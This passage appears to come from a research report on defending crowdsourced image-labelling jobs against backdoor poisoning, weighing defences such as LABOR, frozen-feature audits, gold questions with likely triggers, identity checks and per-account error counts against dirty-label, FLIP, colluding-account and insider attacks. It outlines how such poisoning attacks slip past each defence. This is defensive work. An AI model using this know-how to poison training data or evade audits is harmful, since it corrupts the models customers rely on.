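With ten classes, the human step involves looking at no more than 200 pictures, so the customer could do it without trusting any labeller. Luo and colleagues calculate that if 80% of a group's pictures belong to one class, a majority of 15 random pictures will identify that class 99.6% of the time. Their calculation assumes that the person recognises every picture, and they don't report testing the step on labellers.

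In the main CIFAR-10 test, 500 of the 50,000 pictures carried a white square and a false label. LABOR cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 11.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.7%. It deleted 5,253 pictures, more than 90% of them clean. That total is surprisingly low, because the grouping was only 82.5% accurate and should have put about 8,750 pictures in the wrong group. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, LABOR deleted 28,579 of 100,000 pictures.

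LABOR doesn't work against clean-label attacks, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, because the group and the label agree. It should work against label-only attacks for the same reason it works against dirty-label ones, but the tests here all altered the items as well as the labels.

### Who labels what, and how often

Platforms can also make an attack harder during labelling. These measures have much less evidence behind them than the software defences. The cost estimates below assume a job with 50,000 photographs, three labellers per photograph and 300 accounts.

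Random assignment stops attackers from choosing which pictures they label, though the evidence that this protects a dataset is indirect. FLIP was much weaker when its attacker had only a random fifth of CIFAR-10, but Xu and colleagues' attack still usually worked with a tenth, so random assignment can't be the only protection. It has little downside on simple jobs, but on specialist work it may send pictures to people who can't judge them. It also needs a limit on answers per account, since an attacker who does a third of the work through one account will still see many of their targets. A limit of 1,000 answers would mean recruiting at least 150 labellers.

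Extra labels help most on pictures that are likely to be mislabelled. Choosing pictures on which labellers disagree misses those on which colluders agree on a false label, but an audit on frozen features doesn't depend on the votes. If the customer sent the 2,981 pictures that the audit would delete to five new labellers each, the extra answers, about 14,900 of them, would add 10% to the original labelling bill, and the customer would keep most of the pictures.

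Relabelling the flagged items should reduce the number of false labels substantially. With 30% of accounts hostile, about 216 of 1,000 intended false labels survive a three-way vote. If the audit flags 90% of these and five randomly chosen labellers vote again, about 53 remain, assuming that honest labellers are always right. Taking the new labellers from a separate firm would help further. Dey and Islam describe relabelling as an obvious next step but tested only deletion, so the effect of relabelling on a backdoor is still unmeasured.

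### Test questions, reports and picture size

Ordinary gold questions rarely include the pictures an attacker has chosen to mislabel, so a customer could add some with likely triggers, such as sunglasses or stickers. For example, a labeller who calls every table with a pencil on it a "chair" would fail all five of five gold questions showing such tables. An honest labeller who is right 90% of the time would fail all five about once in 100,000 tests. But covering the 80 kinds of object in MS-COCO this way would take 400 questions per labeller, and combinations of objects would take more. Even 50 questions for each of 300 labellers would add 15,000 answers, a 10% increase.

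These questions wouldn't catch FLIP, because a FLIP attacker puts false labels on pictures without the trigger and could label pictures with the trigger correctly. Colluders may also recognise gold questions by sharing information, as Checco and colleagues showed. The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a system that assigns gold questions at random and disguises them from people with many accounts. The system kept the combined labels accurate under attack, but the survey doesn't connect it with backdoors.

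An "image looks altered" box would let honest labellers report a trigger. It is untested in an ordinary labelling job, but studies of people looking for poison suggest it would help catch patches but do little against faint changes. The customer could reduce false alarms by reviewing a picture only when two of its three labellers tick the box. The table applies this rule to 500 triggered pictures in the batch, using the rates for briefed viewers of patched traffic signs and for Zeng and colleagues' inspectors. It treats the labellers' ticks as independent.

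| Trigger | Triggered pictures sent for review | Clean pictures sent for review |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | About 489 | About 530 |
| Faint changes | Under 27 | About 1,160 |

In the first row, nearly half of the pictures sent for review would be poisoned. Ordinary labellers would probably notice fewer patches, and several might tick the box for the same odd but unpoisoned picture. Only around 1,000 to 1,200 pictures would need review, but the extra box would slow down all 150,000 answers.

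Showing labellers the picture at the model's input size would expose image-scaling camouflage, because they would see the truck hidden in the deer photograph and label it "truck". No experiment described here tested this on labellers. Small pictures are also harder to recognise, so labelling would be less accurate. Showing both sizes would avoid this but take more time. Switching to area scaling blocks the attack without involving labellers and requires almost nothing from the customer.

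### Identity checks and records

Voting works only if the accounts belong to different people. *AVeCQ* (2023), a design for an anonymous crowdsourcing system, relies on a trusted registration authority to stop people from joining a task under several identities. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* describes grouping accounts that behave alike and testing the groups with gold questions. This could catch careless fraudsters who copy answers between accounts. It may work less well against attackers who label nearly everything correctly, because careful honest workers also give similar answers.

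Nobody seems to have measured how many poisoned labels identity checks prevent. A single check at registration fails if the owner later sells the account. Repeated checks would make selling accounts harder, but they take labellers' time and create sensitive records that intruders can steal, as lawsuits allege happened in the Mercor breach.

Records of who gave each label are cheap to keep and could reveal much more than a labeller's average accuracy. Suppose 30 of the 300 accounts label 1,000 chosen trucks "deer". Each account gives 500 answers, including about 50 for trucks, and a hostile account mislabels about ten of those as deer. An honest labeller who is wrong 10% of the time makes about 50 mistakes. If those mistakes are spread evenly over the classes, on average fewer than one is a truck labelled "deer". A customer who counts each type of mistake separately can therefore easily pick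 out the hostile accounts.

This calculation is untested and assumes that the customer can estimate the correct labels, for example from the audit or a trusted sample. It works less well for dogs and cats, which honest people often confuse, and for attacks that spread false labels over many classes. Someone who misunderstood the guidelines could also look like an attacker, so the customer should relabel an account's work before accusing its owner.

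Records can also help against an insider who changes labels after the vote. If the customer receives every individual answer, they can recount the votes and compare the result with the delivered file. But an insider who can also edit the answers could make them match the file, so someone outside the platform needs to hold a copy. *AVeCQ* uses cryptographic proofs to stop customers from inventing a task's final answer. A platform could in principle give customers a similar proof that the labels follow from the votes, though it wouldn't rule out false votes from real accounts.

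### Defences for each attacker

| Attacker | Defences with experimental support | Untested measures that could help | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of items that honest people label correctly | META-SIFT with a second defence; area scaling against hidden pictures | "Looks altered" box for visible triggers; labelling at the model's input size | Faint triggers designed to get past META-SIFT |
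| Supplier working with dishonest labellers | LABOR; META-SIFT with a second defence | Relabelling by a separate firm | Poisoned pictures that land in the wrong group |
| Single labeller | Frozen-feature audit; random assignment, which weakens FLIP | Gold questions with likely triggers; counting each type of mistake | Attacks that work with a small share of the labels |
| Group of colluding accounts | Frozen-feature audit; several labellers per item while the group is small | Identity checks; limits per account; extra labels on flagged pictures | False labels between similar classes; bought accounts |
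| Insider or intruder at the platform | Frozen-feature audit, if the customer runs it on their own copy of the pictures | Copies of every answer held outside the platform; relabelling by a separate firm | An attack designed around the audit; altered answers in every copy |
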